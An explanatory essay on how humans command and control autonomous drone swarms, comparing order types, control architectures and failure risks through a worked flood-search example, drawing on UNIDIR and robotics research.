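# Command, control and coordination in autonomous swarms

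## What a swarm is and the three layers of human involvement

A swarm is a group of robots or software agents that coordinate their actions towards a shared goal. Each member, or unit, runs its own program and adjusts to what it senses and hears nearby, while one person or a small crew (the operators) gives orders to the group. Engineers borrowed the idea from ants, fish and birds. Much of the research concerns drones, though some groups build swarms of boats or ground robots. Intended uses range from mapping and border patrol to attacks on air defences. Swarms appeal to emergency services because they let responders see more. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes poor situational awareness as a long-recognised bottleneck in disaster zones, and drone swarms as an attempt to relieve it.

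Suppose one operator has 40 drones to search 4 square kilometres of a flooded town for stranded people. If each drone flies at 5 metres a second and its camera covers a strip 50 metres wide, it searches 250 square metres a second. One drone would need 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours, to cover the whole area once. Forty drones sharing the area evenly would need 400 seconds, or under seven minutes, ignoring turns, batteries and wind. If the operator had to steer every drone personally, giving each one 15 seconds of attention, attending to all 40 once would take ten minutes, which is longer than the whole search should take.

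So the operator has to address the group, and something else has to work out which drone goes where. *Swarm Robotics*, a 2020 study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides human involvement in a swarm into three layers: the orders people give (command), the architecture that distributes the tasks (control) and the way the units carry them out together (coordination). Experts disagree, however, about what a swarm is.

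### Light shows, teams and other borderline cases

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli say that no agreed definition of a swarm exists. Their working definition requires several robots that coordinate with one another in pursuit of a common goal. It sets no minimum size, and their short UNIDIR brief from the same study, *Robotic Swarms*, states that there is "no magic number". Some experts would accept two units, while others want at least 40.

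A large number of drones flying together is therefore not necessarily a swarm. Udinmwen (2026), in *China’s latest drone spectacle transformed the night sky*, reported a display of 33,615 drones that broke three world records. Whether they formed a swarm depends on how each drone got its directions, which spectators could not see. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, an external computer commanded each of the 1,218 drones in Intel's show for the 2018 Winter Olympics, and the drones decided nothing. Drones that each follow a pre-planned path may look coordinated, but they are not working together. If one drops out, the others fly on and leave a gap in the picture. The distinction is less clear when drones dodge one another to avoid collisions, because they are then responding to their neighbours to some extent.

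Engineers tend to call a successful drone light show a swarm because 400 drones produced the image of a bird, while biologists and psychologists say it is not one because they care how the image came about. Vega and Nowzari (2025) describe this split in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* and lean towards the biologists' view. They imagine six objects circling a common centre. The objects might be parts of one rotating platform, or an outside force might carry them round separately. Each might be a simple robot that turns one way when it sees another robot in front of it and the other way when it does not, or each might run a controller written specifically to make a circle. An observer who sees only the paths cannot tell which of these is happening, so anyone judging a swarm needs to know the program as well as see a video of a demonstration.

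Vega and Nowzari propose six conditions for a swarm: more than one agent, agents of a similar kind, a group behaviour that an observer can recognise, agents that sense and act for themselves, interaction between them, and no leader or outside control. A flock of starlings meets all six. A drone light show does not, because its drones follow outside control rather than acting for themselves. But there is little consensus on the list. Only four of the thirteen earlier works that Vega and Nowzari checked against it satisfy every condition, and requiring similar agents would exclude mixed groups of aircraft and ground vehicles, which Ekelhof and Persi Paoli accept as swarms.

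Some experts also distinguish swarms from teams of sophisticated robots that share a plan. The usual comparison for such teams is a wolf pack, or a basketball team in which every player knows the play and has a fair idea of what the others will do. CODE, a US military research programme, develops drones of this sort. Outsiders regularly call it a swarm project, but its manager rejects the label. Other experts told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that the distinction is unhelpful or confusing. The comparison is also shaky, because *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) gives a wolf pack as an example of a swarm. Vega and Nowzari argue that if cooperating on a group task is enough to make a group a swarm, a basketball team is one, while starlings that wheel about because each is escaping a predator might not be. Much the same objection applies to UNIDIR's working definition.

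Verbruggen notes that many swarm roboticists do not count a centrally directed group as a swarm, but she includes such groups because people who discuss military policy usually do. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) treats swarming as a mode that a system enters rather than a fixed property of the group. Its robots follow a central planner while communications are good. When the link breaks or the planner becomes too slow, some or all of them switch to rules that need only local information, then return to the planner later. In the flood search, a few drones that lose radio contact behind a hill might swarm for five minutes while the others keep following the planner.

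The broad definition seems more useful for questions about human control. An operator cannot steer 40 drones individually, whether the drones are simple or clever and whether or not one of them acts as planner, and a narrower definition would exclude some of these cases even though they share this problem. The broad definition still excludes the light show with fixed paths, because people did all the coordinating in advance.

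*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reserves the term "swarm agents" for large numbers of small, simple agents, not systems of a few complex ones. Commercial software often uses "swarm" more loosely. In *LLM-Powered Swarms*, Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025) examined OpenAI's Swarm framework, in which programs built on language models work together through written prompts. They used it to simulate a flock in which each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, moves towards their average position and matches their speed and direction. Each language-model agent represented one of these three rules rather than a bird, so every bird needed three prompts at every step. The simulation took about 300 times as long as the ordinary version. Faster models would reduce that figure, but each agent would still compute a single rule rather than act as a member of the flock. Whether a software system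 is a swarm depends on whether its agents adjust to one another in pursuit of a goal.

### Emergent behaviour

Much of the interest in swarms, and much of the worry about them, comes from emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that arises from the interaction between units and that nobody programmed into any one of them. The standard example is an ant colony that settles on the shortest route to food. Scharre (2015) uses it in *Commanding the Swarm* to show what a group without a leader can do. An ant leaves a trail of scent as it walks and tends to take the path that smells strongest. On a path half as long, an ant makes twice as many trips in an hour, so the scent builds up faster and draws more ants, which add more scent. The scent also evaporates, so a longer path that starts with more scent can lose its advantage. No ant compares the two routes or has an instruction to look for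 the shorter one.

Emergent behaviour is only one kind of collective behaviour. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) points out that a group can also act as one because a central computer directs it or because someone programmed the pattern. Experts disagree about how predictable emergent behaviour is, so the designers who wrote a group's program did not necessarily decide what the group does.

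### What soldiers mean by command and control

The vocabulary of the three layers comes from the armed forces, where "command and control" describes relations between people. Command is an individual's authority to direct forces and assign them missions. Control is a commander's authority over part of what subordinate organisations do, together with the responsibility for seeing orders carried out. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli summarise command as the "what" and control as the "how". In their summary, command means perceiving a situation and deciding, while control means communicating the decision, organising people to carry it out, and monitoring the outcome so that the commander can decide again.

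Swarm engineers use "command" and "control" differently from the military, and some military projects avoid the phrase "command and control" because its meaning is disputed. For engineers, "command" still refers to the human's input, but "control" tends to mean the algorithms that carry out the order. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call this "not dissimilar" to the military usage, which is right in that both concern how a decision turns into action. But engineers use "control" for software, while the military uses it for a commander's authority. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recognise this shift when they place the swarm in the military hierarchy. They write that once a person has launched the swarm, it arguably exercises tactical control over its own elements, meaning the detailed local direction of their movements.

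People worry about the extent to which humans influence the outcome of a mission, which Verbruggen calls "human control". Human control in this sense spans all three layers, so it helps to distinguish it from the middle layer, which is only the control architecture.

### UNIDIR's three questions

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ask one question about each layer: what orders humans give, which control architecture determines how tasks are distributed within the swarm, and how the swarm executes those tasks. Orders can be as simple as "go to this location and take some pictures" or as general as securing a perimeter. Depending on the architecture, an order goes to one unit, to several leaders or to all units at once. The units can then coordinate by, for example, following a leader or voting.

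The research behind the framework took place between October and December 2019, in support of the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It consisted of a literature review, 21 interviews and then a focus group of 15 experts in Washington on 3 December. It included no experiments, and no military swarm had been fielded whose use could be studied. The framework therefore organises what specialists thought and had published at the time, and it deserves the trust given to a good secondhand account. Scharre and Verbruggen were among the experts consulted, so agreement among the three accounts is not independent confirmation.

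Scharre's own scheme was simpler. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli drew on Scharre (2014), in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II*, and in his article of the following year he listed four models on a single scale, from the most centralised to the least:

- centralised control, in which a planner tasks every unit
- hierarchical control, in which squad leaders direct the units and answer to controllers above them
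- coordination by consensus, in which units vote or bid
- emergent coordination, in which units simply react to one another

Verbruggen kept all four and sorted them into a centralised and a decentralised pair.

"Hierarchical" describes who assigns tasks, while "consensus" describes how units reach decisions among themselves, so a swarm with squad leaders whose followers vote on the details would need two places on a single scale. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli keep the centralised and hierarchical models as architectures and move consensus and emergent coordination to a separate layer, where either can in principle be combined with any architecture. One benefit is that faults are easier to diagnose. When a search misses a street, the operator may have drawn the boundary badly, the street may have been assigned to a drone that never received the task, or two drones may each have left it to the other,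 and each fault needs a different repair.

The UNIDIR framework has a precedent in Scharre, who had already written that a swarm might use emergent coordination for tactics and central agents for larger manoeuvres while people made the strategic decisions. He mixed his models across levels of an operation, and the UNIDIR framework treats mixing them within a single level as normal too. Robotics researchers make a similar distinction. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) separates how robots coordinate (consensus, following a leader) from how operators steer them. But it counts broadcasting to the whole group and directing chosen leaders as ways of steering, whereas Ekelhof and Persi Paoli put both under architecture. Coordination seems easier to separate from command and control than those two are from each other.

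On one page of their summary, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe control as a relationship between machines. On the page before, and again in their fourth chapter, they describe it as a combination of human-machine and machine-machine relationships. The second description is better because an architecture determines both where a person's order enters the swarm and how it travels from there.

"Behavioural control" is harder to place. Units in such a swarm carry a library of ready-made behaviours, and the operator picks one. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli list the operator's choice as a kind of order and the library as an architecture, then introduce that architecture as a "coordination model", so behavioural control falls in all three layers. One could remove the overlap by assigning the choice to command and the library to the architecture, though the library may well include rules for coordination.

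Two further gaps are less visible. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli write that any coordination method could, in theory, go with any of their four architectures, which would give sixteen combinations for the four methods they describe. But they define centralised control as an arrangement in which units collaborate only through the central controller. It is hard to see how those units could vote among themselves, so some of the sixteen combinations seem unworkable in practice. The second gap is that none of the three questions covers monitoring, which was half of what soldiers meant by control. Monitoring would include who checks the result and whether that person can still change it.

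### One order, three layers

In the flooded town, the operator draws a boundary on a map and orders the drones to search inside it for people and to keep one drone above anyone they find. This is the command layer, which specifies where to search, what to look for and what to do when the drones find it.

The designers of this swarm chose an architecture with four squad leaders. Each leader receives the order, takes one square kilometre and divides it into ten strips, each 100 metres wide and a kilometre long. It searches one strip itself and assigns one to each of its nine followers. A drone searches its strip by flying out and back, a distance of 2 kilometres, which takes the 400 seconds calculated above.

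Four minutes into the search, a drone finds a family on a roof and stops above them. It has flown 1,200 metres, which leaves 800 metres of its return leg unsearched. If the squad coordinates by auction, every drone bids the extra distance it would have to fly to reach this gap after finishing its own strip, and the lowest bid wins. A drone in an adjoining strip wins with a bid of 100 metres. It finishes its own strip at 400 seconds, then takes 20 seconds to cross over and 160 to search the gap, so the squad is done after 580 seconds. The operator sees an alert about the family but may never hear of the auction. If the designers had left such reassignments to the squad leader, the operator would have given the same order, but the gap would have had to wait whenever the leader was out of radio range.

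No person decided which drone would cross over. The drones settled that by auction, but humans were involved at the design stage, when somebody chose the auction and chose distance as the thing to bid, and could have chosen otherwise. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli treat such design choices as a way of controlling a swarm, alongside orders. On Verbruggen's definition, they are human control because they influence the outcome.

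However, different people exercise this control, and at a different time. Verbruggen reports an argument about two American air-defence systems that shows how much this can matter. Commanders who use the naval system Aegis write a doctrine for each mission, with limits to suit the situation, whereas operators of the land-based Patriot choose between modes that its makers programmed in advance. According to this argument, the way Aegis behaves reflects the intent of the mission's commander, while the way Patriot behaves reflects that of its designers and testers. The auction is like Patriot, because whoever wrote it did not know about this flood and might have set the bids differently had they known that the water was rising fastest at one end of the town.

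Choosing a method also gives a designer less control than choosing a result would. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method that explains how individual rules relate to the behaviour of the group, so a designer can choose an auction carefully and still not foresee everything that 40 bidding drones will do. The operator may have even less control, because they can redraw the boundary but can't replace the auction unless the designers provided a way to do so. Longo warns that the operator nearest the system still tends to be blamed when an organisation has not specified who is responsible for what. In the flood search, that would mean blaming the operator for a street missed because of a bidding rule that someone else wrote, perhaps years earlier.

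## Choosing what orders to give

An operator who can't steer 40 drones still has to decide what to tell them. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give five examples of the forms an order to a swarm can take. They noted in 2020 that nobody yet had a validated scheme for directing swarms. The table shows the flood-search order in each form.

| Form of order | The flood-search order | What the drones decide |
|---|---|---|
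| Low-level order | Search everything inside this boundary and keep one drone above anyone you find. | Which drone searches which strip, and which one stays behind |
| Higher-level intent | Find the people in most danger and help the boats reach them. | What counts as danger, where to look first and how to help |
| Stored behaviour | Run "area search". Later, run "hold above person". | Movement and spacing, within a fixed program |
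| Plan approval | Go ahead with your proposal to move ten drones to the riverside. | Which plans to propose, and how to carry out an approved one |
| Limits of space and time | Stay inside this boundary, below 60 metres, and land within 20 minutes. | Everything else |

### Spelling out the task or stating the aim

Even low-level orders, which look safest because they leave little to interpretation, depend on definitions programmed in advance. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of an order to go to an area, look for red things and form a protective boundary around them. Before a swarm can obey it, somebody has to program what counts as a red thing and a protective boundary. By 2020, swarms could follow low-level orders to form a shape, search an area or patrol a perimeter, at least in tests and simulations.

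In the flood search, "anyone" needs a definition because the software could count 12 people on a school roof as one find or as 12. If it counts each person separately, 12 of the 40 drones will stop above the school, and the swarm will lose 30 per cent of its search capacity. The operator therefore needs to know how the software defines the words in an order.

An operator has less to do at the start when an order states an aim. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give a firefighting example in which a person tells the swarm to secure a perimeter and create a path for emergency vehicles, and the robots work out together what securing a perimeter involves. But they thought it unreasonable at the time to expect robots to carry out an order like "take that hill".

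A rescuer told to find the people in most danger would draw on experience. Drones need an explicit measure of danger, and a poor one can look sensible until it fails. If they rank places by the number of people there, they will attend to the school roof before a lone driver whose car is filling with water. The operator has to know how the swarm ranks danger, but may find out only by watching where the drones go. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider it particularly hard to convey intent, whether from commander to swarm or from swarm to supervisor.

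### Choosing a stored behaviour

With a library of stored behaviours, the operator switches between programs while the drones handle movement, obstacles and communication. The group's actions are more predictable because engineers wrote the programs in advance, but it is hard to know what a program will look like when 40 drones run it in a particular town.

People can learn to choose the right orders to some extent. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, a survey by Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), describes an experiment in which operators tried to make a simulated swarm cover as much ground as possible among obstacles. They chose between a program that made the robots disperse and one that made them gather. Over 50 trials the share of correct choices rose from 60 to 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Even with only two options and plenty of practice, the operators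 still chose wrongly about one time in five.

A library can also lack the behaviour the situation calls for. If a drone's microphone picks up shouting from an attic, but the drone only has programs for people its camera can see, none of the operator's choices will quite fit. Some designs let each robot change behaviour by itself when it detects something, for example from searching to tracking. The operator is then choosing a set of triggers as well, and needs to know what they are.

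### Approving the swarm's own plans

The CODE programme turned the usual order of events around. As DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) set out the idea, the aircraft would continually assess themselves and their surroundings and recommend actions to a human supervisor. The supervisor would approve, disapprove or tell them to collect more data. (DARPA is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which ran the programme.)

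When the swarm proposes orders, the operator does not have to compose them, but must know what other work a proposal would displace in order to judge it. Suppose that 20 drones are about to search the western half of the flooded town, which would take 400 seconds. The swarm proposes sending ten of them to the riverside, where the water is rising. The remaining ten would need 800 seconds to search the western half. If the screen shows only that the riverside search will finish sooner, the operator may approve the proposal without noticing that it delays the western search.

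Approval also depends on a radio link. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports three weeks of tests in Arizona with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. The aircraft began under a mission commander's supervision. When communications failed, they continued to follow the intent of the mission plan without live human direction. The announcement presents this as a success, but it doesn't give a failure rate or record how often the commander rejected a proposal. DARPA (2019) reports that in a further test in February 2019, six aircraft completed their objectives without communications or satellite positioning.

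So the supervisor's approval mattered only while the link lasted, and after that the aircraft worked from intent. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Looming Swarm* (2019), CODE's programme manager, Scott Wierzbanowski, also described the operator as a strategist who provides "commander's intent" while the system works out what it can do. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite CODE as an example of both plan approval and stored behaviours. One system can evidently combine three of the five forms, and a buyer who hears that a person approves the plans should ask what happens when that person is out of contact.

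### Drawing a box

Limits of space and time are the form of order that demanded the biggest change of habit from military planners. In a 2016 test over California, three fighter jets released more than 100 Perdix micro-drones, which had no leader and adjusted to one another in flight. Will Roper, who had overseen the project at the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he had struggled even to find a test range. Officials asked him for the flight plan of each drone. He didn't have one, because the drones would "do their own thing", but he could draw a box and make sure that they stayed inside it. Planners, he said, had to move from "you need a flight plan" to "you need a box". (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli attribute the test to the Air Force, where Roper was working by the time he told the story. The magazine credits the Strategic Capabilities Office and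 the Navy's air systems command.)

A range safety officer most needs to know where the drones will not be, and a box specifies that. The idea was less novel than Roper's story suggests, because fighter crews already search for targets within an assigned area, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out. But a box is only as reliable as each drone's estimate of its own position. A drone that has lost satellite positioning can drift over the boundary while its software still places it inside.

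Limits also don't give the swarm a task. Forty drones that never take off would obey an order to stay inside the boundary and below 60 metres. A limit can even prevent the swarm from carrying out another order. If every drone must land within 20 minutes, a drone hovering above a stranded family will leave them when its time is up, unless somebody has written an exception.

The flood search would need more than one of the five forms of order. A sensible mixture would be limits to keep the drones away from rescue helicopters, a low-level order for the search itself, and plan approval for any change that delays the search of part of the town by more than a few minutes. Higher-level intent seems the riskiest form here, because the drones would decide who is in most danger, and the operator is best placed to make that decision.

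### Why most orders work indirectly

Kolling and colleagues classify orders to a swarm by what each order changes. The operator can switch the algorithm that the units run, change its parameters, steer selected units (usually called leaders), or alter the environment that the units sense.

The four levers only partly match UNIDIR's five forms. Switching algorithms is the same as choosing a stored behaviour. But UNIDIR uses "parameters" to mean limits on where and when a swarm may operate, while the survey uses it to mean numbers inside the algorithm, such as the distance that drones try to keep from their neighbours. Raising that distance from 50 to 60 metres would keep every drone inside the boundary but leave 10-metre gaps in coverage, because each camera covers a strip 50 metres wide. Plan approval has no equivalent among the four levers because Kolling and colleagues define swarms narrowly.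 They class groups that form explicit plans as a different kind of multi-robot system, so a swarm in their sense has no plan to submit for approval.

Most of the operator's controls are indirect because, by the same definition, such a swarm's group behavior is emergent. The operator can only change how the units react or what they react to.

A well-known model of animal groups illustrates control through parameters. Each animal moves away from neighbours that are very close, lines up with those a little further off and moves towards those further away still. The only settings are the sizes of these three zones. The group may mill about, circle in a ring or travel in parallel, depending on the zone sizes and how the animals start out. An operator who wants a ring can't select it directly, so they have to know which sizes produce one from what the group is doing now.

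Steering a leader feels more direct, but the operator controls only the leader. Suppose each drone takes the average heading of its ten nearest neighbours, and one of the ten is a leader the others can't identify. If the leader turns by 90 degrees, the average shifts by only 9. The turn may spread as other drones respond, or it may die out. Still, in a small user study that Kolling and colleagues describe, swarms found radiation sources significantly better when a person steered one of the robots than when they worked without human control.

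Changing the environment is the most indirect of the four methods. The operator places a virtual beacon or lays down a virtual scent, like an ant's trail, and the units respond when they come across it, following the same rules as before. For example, an operator might mark the riverside as attractive, but the number of drones that went there would depend on how many passed near the mark. The method can handle very large swarms, at least in simulation, where operators have used virtual scents to control up to 50,000 robots. Another simulated system let the operator mark regions as "hot" or "cold", and each aircraft had a conformity setting that determined whether it responded to the marks. Its designers ran no user study.

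Ordering a swarm to switch algorithms is the most direct way to control it, because every unit that receives the order runs the program the operator chose. The group's behavior still depends on how the units interact.

### An early comparison of two methods

Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the survey, published *Human-Swarm Interaction* in 2013. They described it as the first study to compare two basic ways of directing a swarm. They recruited 32 people, most of them students, to run simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots. Items of information appeared at random on a map and lost value until a robot came close enough to collect them. The robots also had to stay linked to a base station by a chain of radio contacts. The score was the amount of information that reached the base.

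Participants could choose among seven behaviours, including stopping, spreading out and moving to a point, but each participant had only one way to assign them. Some drew a rectangle around a group of robots and gave those robots a behaviour, which the robots kept as they moved. Others placed beacons, and any robot that came within range of a beacon took on its behaviour. After 25 minutes of training, everyone completed seven five-minute missions on maps ranging from open ground to cluttered rooms.

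Selection did better in missions with 100 robots, with a mean score of 779 against 627 for beacons, out of an average of 1,875 available points. Each beacon instruction affected 30 robots on average, against 10 for each selection, and participants whose beacons affected more robots tended to score lower. A beacon affects any robot that passes, including those already doing something useful. The gap grew with swarm size. According to the fitted trend, scores fell by about 120 points with selection and 220 with beacons as swarms grew from 50 robots to 200, although the experimenters had weakened the individual robots in larger swarms to keep the overall capability similar. With 50 robots, beacon users collected a slightly larger share of the information, 39 per cent against 37.

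Both methods look worse when compared with having no operator. A swarm that wandered at random and stopped to collect whatever it found averaged 847. The experimenters also ran robots that simply wandered, as they would have if a participant had started the mission and then done nothing. These robots beat the human operators on the open map, and there was no significant difference on three of the four maps with obstacles. Some of the participants' orders must have been worse than no order, so a designer who adds a new kind of command should test it against leaving the swarm alone.

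Selection beat beacons under limited conditions. Selection depends on knowing where the robots are, and participants could see the position of every robot in contact with the base. A beacon can broadcast to nearby robots without anyone knowing their positions. In a flooded town with patchy radio coverage, that could matter more than the difference in scores. The participants were also beginners, tested on a single task, and Kolling and colleagues suspected that beacons need more training.

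### Playbooks

An operator given only a library of behaviours has to work out which ones to combine for a mission. With a playbook, part of that work is already done. The operator calls a play and can adjust it to the situation.

*Mission-based Architecture for Swarm Composability* (Giles, 2018), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, divides a mission into phases, phases into tactics, tactics into plays and plays into algorithms. It starts with the mission, whereas most earlier methods started with the behaviour of individual agents and worked up. In the flood search, the first sweep of the town might be a phase, covering the riverside a tactic, flying parallel strips a play and keeping a set distance from neighbours an algorithm. A later thesis from the school, *Behavioral Composition for Heterogeneous Swarms* (2022), builds tactics for particular missions from general plays that can be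 used in many missions. One of its aims was to let people without specialist training configure a swarm.

DARPA's OFFSET programme, which developed swarms for use in cities, adopted a similar hierarchy of tactics, primitives and algorithms. Taranta, Seiwert and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, describe a system built on it. A tactic organises the group, while a primitive is something a single robot does. The tactic "overhead scan", for instance, divides an area into regions and sends drones to them with the primitive "move to". People who know nothing about robot software can write new tactics. In the programme's last field experiment, in November 2021, one user controlled 174 air and ground vehicles, although other people watched over the machines' health and handled them on the ground. (How many units one person can supervise is a question for the section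 on supervision.)

The operator gives orders to this system by drawing the symbol for a tactic on a map. When the software recognises the symbol, it places an icon on the map, and the operator fills in any details and issues the order. The icon's position is part of the order, because the tactic for scanning a building applies to the building closest to the icon. This saves time in open country, but on a street of terraced houses an icon a few metres out of place would send the drones to the wrong house.

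The software can also misread the symbol. Its recogniser was right 95 per cent of the time with two stored examples of each drawing, and more examples improve it. At 95 per cent accuracy, an operator who draws 20 orders has a 64 per cent chance of at least one misreading, if errors are independent. Most misreadings should be harmless because the wrong icon appears on the map before the order goes out and the operator can correct it, but the risk is greater when the operator is in a hurry.

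### A language for both people and machines

The defence analyst Andrew Ilachinski, quoted by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, described a problem that underlies all these methods. An order language for swarms has to be mathematically precise enough to produce unambiguous behaviour, yet simple enough for an operator who may not know how to program.

Each requirement makes the other harder to meet. The instruction to keep one drone above anyone found is easy to say, but the drones also need rules for whether a group counts as one find, how long to stay, what to do when the battery runs low, and whether to follow a person who starts to swim. During the flood, an operator would need longer to specify all this than the seven minutes the search should take. Human subordinates fill such gaps with judgement. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, expects orders for autonomous systems to be more analytical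 than orders for people, with many more options and decision paths written out. A playbook lets people do that work in advance, but the operator can then give only the orders they thought to include.

Language models could let the operator speak normally while keeping the precise commands. The operator might say "check the streets by the river first", and the model would turn this into a play, an area on the map and a priority. Speed is less of an obstacle than in the flocking simulation by Rahman and colleagues, because here the model has to run only once for each order.

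The model still has to resolve the ambiguity. "By the river" could mean within 50 metres of the water or within 500. A model that picks one without asking has made a decision about the search that the operator may not know about. Devitt looks to image generators for a hint of how people might one day command machines. A magazine's design lead tried hundreds of phrases on DALL-E before it produced a suitable picture of an astronaut. That much trial and error would be a bigger problem for a swarm than for a designer, who can throw away a bad picture, because searching the wrong streets uses up time and battery.

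Showing the translated order on a map before sending it would catch many mistakes, including a wrong boundary, but would be much less likely to reveal a missing condition. If the model dropped the instruction to keep a drone above anyone found, the search pattern on the screen would still look right. For the same reason, a low error rate means little if it counts only the commands that the swarm's software accepted. Operators need to know how often the translated order would have made the swarm do what they meant. A fair test would include vague and incomplete orders, since people under pressure give many of them.

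### Orders for when nobody can be reached

All of this assumes that the operator can send an order when one is needed, which the CODE tests show is not always possible. Devitt proposes that commanders authorise a system's actions beforehand, in a document called an advance control directive. It is based on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. One of Devitt's less controversial examples is a set of rules for robots that enter underground tunnels to find and help trapped miners.

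A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, technical experts and people with operational experience, using simulations that slow fast decisions enough for people to think about them. For a swarm, the team would run many risky scenarios and study how the results varied. The finished directive would describe the machines and the conditions they can cope with, the missions they may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and the records the machines must keep. It would also separate functions that the manufacturer designed from behaviour that the commander authorised. In the flood search, someone would therefore have to explain the drones' bidding rule to the operator before launch, when the operator could still object to it.

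Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is not encouraging. Advance care directives have helped some patients, but there is ample evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition can change quickly and in ways nobody planned for. Devitt answers that autonomous systems, unlike patients, can be limited to functions for which planning works. This is more persuasive for a single robot in a mine than for a swarm, because a list of permitted functions for each unit doesn't determine what the group will do. Devitt concedes that such a contract may not fully explain emergent behaviour. The commander who signs it must also receive all the relevant information, or they have not really made the decision.

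Devitt wants directives to cover failures to act as well as actions, and asks whether an autonomous vessel on another mission should help people stranded nearby. A similar problem arises in the flood search if a drone that has lost contact detects someone on a roof just outside the boundary. Its limits require it to turn back, and its search order covers only people inside the boundary. Unless the operator gave it instructions for this case before launch, the drone will fly away.

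## Choosing an architecture that distributes the tasks

An order to search the flooded town has to become 40 separate jobs before the drones can carry it out. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe four architectures for dividing the work: centralised, hierarchical, ensemble-level and behavioural control.

### How an order reaches 40 drones

Under centralised control, the operator sends the order to one drone, the central controller. The controller divides the town into 40 strips, keeps one for itself and assigns one to each of the other 39 drones. Drones may have their neighbours' positions, but all collaboration goes through the controller, much as pilots fly their own aircraft while air traffic control coordinates them. The controller can reassign the strip of any other drone that crashes. If the controller itself crashes, the others may finish their current strips but will get no new ones.

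The controller in this scheme is one of the robots in the swarm. A person on the ground could assign the strips instead, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli say the result would arguably no longer be a swarm.

Hierarchical control uses squad leaders, as in the earlier example with four squads of ten. With five squads of eight instead, each leader directs seven followers in a fifth of the town. If a follower crashes, the leader can reassign its strip to another drone in the squad. A leader's crash leaves seven drones without instructions, while the other four squads carry on. A larger swarm can have leaders of leaders.

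Under ensemble-level control, one broadcast gives all 40 drones the order and the boundary but no individual assignments. The drones have to settle among themselves which of them searches which strip, for instance by auction. Scharre expected human control to shift towards the swarm as a whole as swarms grow. No single crash cuts off the other drones, but they have to notice that one has gone. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an Australian Army article, gives the example of a mapping swarm. If every drone maps only its own segment, losing one leaves a hole in the map, whereas a "self-healing" swarm redistributes the missing segment.

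Behavioural control also needs only one broadcast, but the operator uses it to name a stored program, such as "area search". The program determines how a drone picks its strip and what it does when a neighbour disappears. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare the library of programs to standing operating procedures, which tell people how to act in situations that planners foresaw. The boundary with ensemble-level control is blurry, since drones that interpret a broadcast order are also running prewritten programs. The main difference is whether the operator or the drones choose the program.

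### What one failure costs

Suppose each drone has a 10 per cent chance of failing during the search, independently of the others. A lone controller then fails with probability 0.1. With five leaders, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. A swarm divided into squads is therefore about four times as likely to lose a leader as a centralised swarm is to lose its controller, but each leader that fails strands only seven drones instead of 39. All five leaders would fail in about one in 100,000 searches.

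The averages are closer than one might expect from these figures. In the last column of the table, a drone counts as working if both it and any drone that instructs it survive.

| Architecture | Messages to pass on one order | Other drones that one failure can strand | Average number working, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 40 (1 to the controller, 39 from it) | 39 | 32.5 |
| Hierarchical | 40 (5 to the leaders, 35 from them) | 7 | 32.9 |
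| Ensemble-level | 1 | 0 | 36 |
| Behavioural | 1 | 0 | 36 |

Dividing the swarm into squads barely changes the average. It mostly replaces an occasional failure of the whole search with a more frequent loss of part of it. A rescue service would probably prefer the squads, because it could send boats to cover a fifth of the town but not all of it. The table also understates what stranded drones could do, since they could at least finish their strips and fly home.

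Centralised and hierarchical control need the same number of messages, but the five leaders can all transmit at once if each squad has its own radio channel. If a message takes 0.1 seconds, the order reaches the last drone after 4 seconds under centralised control, 1.2 seconds under hierarchical control and 0.1 seconds by broadcast. These differences matter little in a search that lasts 400 seconds, but they would matter if the swarm had to replan every few seconds.

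The drones still have to exchange messages after the single broadcast, so the total communication is greater than it first appears. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) describes a simulation in which drones without a central controller arrange themselves into a picture. Each drone sends one message per time step, but the message contains an entry for every position in the picture. If the flood-search drones used this scheme, with an entry for each of the 40 strips, they would together send 1,600 entries at every step, whereas a central controller would send 39 instructions once.

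### Succession

A centralised swarm can survive the loss of its controller if another drone takes over. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mention two possible rules for choosing the successor, which could be the surviving drone with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest. The successor must have the hardware and software to act as controller.

If three of the 40 drones can succeed one another as controller, the probability that all three fail is 0.001, and the average number of working drones rises from 32.5 to almost 36, about the same as with a broadcast. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli write that a centralised swarm is only as resilient as the percentage of its units that can take control. When failures are independent, however, the number of such units matters more than the percentage, because three capable drones protect a swarm of 400 from losing its controller as well as they do a swarm of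 40.

Failures often aren't independent. The three capable drones might share a faulty battery design, or one squall might bring them all down. If there is a 5 per cent chance of an event that disables every possible controller, adding successors will never bring the risk of having no controller below 5 per cent.

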